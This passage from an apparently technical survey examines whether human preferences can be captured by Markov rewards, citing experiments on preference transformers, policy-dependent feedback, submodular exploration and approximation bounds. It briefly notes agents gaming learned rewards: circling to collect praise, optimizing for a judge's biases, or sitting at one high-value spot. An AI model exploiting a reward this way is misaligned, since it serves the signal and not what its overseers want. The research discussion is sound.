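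Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preference Transformer* that this method assumes each reward depends only on the current state and action, and that people give every step equal weight. Skalse and Abate conclude more generally that reward-learning models are wrong whenever no Markov reward can express people's preferences.

In the cupboard example, suppose each clip is one round, and Alice always prefers a pair to two cups, a pair to two saucers, and two cups to two saucers. Bob can collect a pair in either order, so there are five comparisons. The rewards that best explain her answers again rank two cups first. They imply that she would choose a pair over two cups only 37% of the time, when she always does. Asking each question a thousand times gives the same rewards.

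A poor fit may come from disagreement among the people who gave the labels, rather than from judgments that depend on history. *PrefMoE* (2026) points out that most methods fit a single reward to labels from many people, and it models several sources of preferences instead. Fitting models with and without memory to the same labels tests history dependence more directly.

### Models with and without memory

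Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) ran this test on five tasks in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. In one of them, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure zone gives any reward, but the state records only the agent's position. The models learned from each run's total return, without seeing the individual rewards. Over ten repeats, the Markov model's mean squared error in predicting returns was 7.76. Three models with LSTMs, neural networks that update a memory at each step, had errors between 0.36 and 0.49.

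The memory models were also robust to wrong labels. In nearly every test, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best memory model did as badly as the Markov model with correct ones. However, a program produced all the labels, using rewards that the researchers had made history-dependent. The experiment therefore shows how much a wrong Markov assumption hurts performance, but not how often the assumption is wrong for people.

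Kim and colleagues used human comparisons, which they made themselves. For each task they compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips, fitted three reward models to the answers, and trained agents on each model. The table gives average scores over eight runs, along with those of agents trained on the benchmark's own reward:

| Tasks | Markov model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's reward |
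|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The Preference Transformer clearly did best, but memory may not be the reason. The LSTM also has memory, but it did worse than the Markov model on the robot arm. Unlike the other two models, the Preference Transformer gives some moments more weight than others. It also did well when a program generated the preferences from a Markov reward, where memory isn't needed to explain the labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that its rewards are easier to learn from.

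Their backflip experiment is better evidence that the reward needs memory. With 300 human comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do two backflips in a single jump, which requires a reward that depends on how many times the robot has turned. An agent with a Markov reward model failed to learn this.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested people's judgments directly. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers had programmed the dog in advance. In its first two attempts, it crossed the green cells, took a safe detour or took the shortest safe route, depending on the participant's group. On the third attempt, every dog took the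 detour. These are the ratings for the first step of that attempt:

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, so no Markov reward could match the ratings. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. Participants seem to have praised or punished the detour depending on whether it was an improvement.

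MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Suppose three actions have returns of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about 1 for a learner that nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 for one that nearly always takes the best.

The experiment shows that the participants' ratings weren't rewards, but not that their goal depended on history, since the dog's task was easy to express as a Markov reward. An agent that tries to maximize such ratings can learn to go around in circles collecting praise. MacGlashan and colleagues instead used each rating to adjust the policy directly, and taught a physical robot five behaviors this way.

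*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people also judge intermediate steps against alternatives they imagine, instead of adding up rewards. But this doesn't necessarily make a task inexpressible. If people compare each action with the best one available, the regret for taking action a in state s is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where V\*(s) is the highest expected return from s. In a fixed environment, this depends only on s and a. A policy's expected discounted regret is V\*(s₀) − V(π), where V(π) is the policy's expected return from the starting state s₀, so a reward equal to minus the regret ranks all policies exactly as the original reward did. This argument fails if people compare actions with the learner's current behavior, because their standard then changes as the learner improves.

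Other recent papers add little direct evidence about people. *PrefMoE* cites earlier work for its claim that human preferences often depend on history. *RLAF* (2025) learns history-dependent rewards from comparisons, but a finite automaton makes the comparisons, not a person. *RLAF* also proves that its method finds a nearly optimal policy, assuming the learned reward can express the task. That assumption would fail if the reward model were Markov and the task inexpressible.

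### Would a richer state solve the problem?

The limitation could lie in the state rather than the reward, since a Markov reward could express Alice's task if Bob's state recorded what he took from the last cupboard. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* likewise defines preferences relative to a chosen record of the past, so the same plan can be better or worse after a traumatic history than after an elating one.

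A language model's state is usually defined as all the text so far, so a reward for the next word can depend on every earlier word and still be Markov. A reward model that reads a whole answer has access to this history, unlike one that is given only a robot's current position.

The objection is correct about many tasks, including the cupboards, the key and the backflips. But Alice may not control what Bob's state contains, and Abel and colleagues note that she may know much more about the task than Bob can perceive or represent. Giving the memory only to the reward function isn't enough. In experiments by Early and colleagues, agents that received the correct rewards but couldn't see the hidden information performed poorly.

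Sometimes the missing information is the judge's internal state. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) cites neuroscience research as evidence that people's responses depend on partly hidden internal states. Early and colleagues add that some of the history dependence may be bias, such as judging a clip mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A model with enough memory would learn to predict this bias, and Bob would then optimize for it. The model would predict Alice's judgments more accurately, but it would not necessarily be a better model of what she wants.

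A richer state can also require much more memory and computation, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study tasks in which each visit adds less to the score if the agent has already visited similar places. Recording the full history makes these tasks expressible, but they can still be hard to solve. They show that even when each action's outcome is certain, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best score on all such tasks, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial randomized algorithm.

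Some tasks remain inexpressible even when the reward can depend on the complete history of each run, such as moving in the same direction in every run or succeeding with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Language models can face the same limit. Suppose Alice wants a chatbot to tell different jokes to different people who send the same request. If each reply's reward depends only on the text of its own conversation, the expected reward of a varied mix is the average of the rewards for the individual jokes, so telling everybody the highest-scoring joke earns at least as much.

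### How much a Markov approximation can lose

The size of the fitting error limits how much Alice can lose. If every policy's value is within ε of her score for it, then the policy with the highest value has a score within 2ε of the best. Alice's favorite policy has a value at most ε below its score. The highest-value policy has at least that value, and its score is at most ε below its own value. In the cupboard example, ε is 3, so she could lose at most 6. She actually loses 2, the difference between her scores for a pair and for two cups.

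Skalse and Abate left open whether one can bound the worst-case loss from replacing several objectives with a single reward. For the objective min(J₁, J₂), a one-state example rules out any guarantee that holds in all environments. The first objective gives a reward of 1 only for action a₁, and the second gives a reward of 1 only for action a₂. With γ = 1/2, a policy that tosses a coin at every step has an expected return of 1 on both objectives, so it scores 1. Any Markov reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action and therefore scores 0, so an agent can lose the entire achievable score even if it optimizes the reward perfectly.

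The loss can be smaller in the alternating environment with the same two rewards, where Alice can make π₁₂ the only optimal policy and keep 2/3 of the best possible score. Weighted sums of the two rewards do worse, because none of them makes π₁₂ or π₂₁ the only optimal policy. So although weighted sums are the only Markov rewards that can express a multi-objective task exactly, they aren't always the best approximations.

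There are useful guarantees for tasks with diminishing returns, which Prajapat and colleagues call *submodular*. Suppose Alice replaces her score for a whole run with a Markov reward that pays for each visit what it would be worth on its own. Let k, the *curvature*, be the largest fraction of that worth that a visit can lose because of the others. Then, for every run,

(1 − k) × total reward ≤ Alice's score ≤ total reward

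The policy with the highest expected reward therefore achieves at least 1 − k times the best possible expected score. Its expected score is at least 1 − k times its expected reward, and its expected reward is at least that of Alice's best policy. The expected reward of Alice's best policy is at least that policy's expected score.

For example, suppose a drone has ten steps to survey ten places. One place is worth 3 and the others are worth 2 each, and the drone can fly from any place to any other in one step. The Markov reward gives 3 for every step at the best place, so the drone stays there. If repeat visits are worth half as much as first visits, the drone scores 16.5, while a tour of all ten places scores 21. The loss is 21%, within the guaranteed limit of 50%. If repeat visits are worth nothing, k is 1 and there is no guarantee. The drone then scores 3, a loss of 86%.

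Prajapat and colleagues saw the same behavior in experiments. With a reward of this kind, a simulated drone meant to survey gorilla nests across a sanctuary got stuck over one area with many nests. A simulated race car and a four-legged robot, meant to cover as much ground as possible, learned to stay where they were. Agents that received credit only for what each step added learned to explore.

These failures may come from a poor choice of reward. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the state includes a clock, Alice can make the full tour optimal by rewarding the drone for being at each place at the right time. De Santi, Prajapat and Krause (2024), in *Global Reinforcement Learning*, search for such rewards automatically. Their method starts with any run, computes what each visit adds to the ones before it, uses these amounts as Markov rewards to find a new run, and repeats the process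 from that run. When outcomes are deterministic, the score never falls between rounds. In three tasks on a grid with 400 states, the method did significantly better than rewarding each visit for its value on its own.

De Santi and colleagues also study increasing returns, where visits are worth more in combination. Here k is the largest fraction of a visit's worth that can depend on other visits. They bound the loss after one round of their method by (2k − k²)/(1 − k) of the best score, which exceeds 100% once k is above about 0.38. Rewarding each visit by its worth on its own gives a better guarantee. Alice's score is then at least the total reward and at most 1/(1 − k) times it, so the same argument limits the loss to a fraction k of the best score. If an item is worthless alone but valuable in combination, like a saucer that needs a cup, k is 1 and neither guarantee helps.

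Alice can also compromise by adding a little memory. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, prove that a reward based on the current position and the last m positions keeps at least 1 − cₘ of the best score. Here cₘ is the largest fraction of a visit's added value that visits more than m steps ago can remove. Their example is a team of drones monitoring traffic. Information about a road goes out of date, so a visit to the road regains its value over time, and cₘ = e^(−β(m + 1)), where β is the rate of recovery. With β = 0.4, the guarantee for a single drone improves quickly, but so does the number of states:

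| Earlier positions remembered | Guaranteed share of the best score | Maximum number of states at each step, 25-cell grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25 |
| 3 | 80% | 390,625 |
| 9 | 98% | about 95 trillion |

If roads never regain their value, cₘ is 1 for any memory shorter than the whole run, and the guarantee is zero.

Finding the best joint policy for a team takes time exponential in the number of drones, so Zolfimoselo and colleagues optimize one drone's policy at a time. With three remembered positions, this lowers the guarantee from 80% to 44%, apart from a small sampling error. In simulations with 20 drones, remembering more positions raised the score most when roads recovered slowly. With 20 times as much computing time, a method without this guarantee scored up to 6% higher for teams of up to 15 drones, but it did worse for a team of 30.
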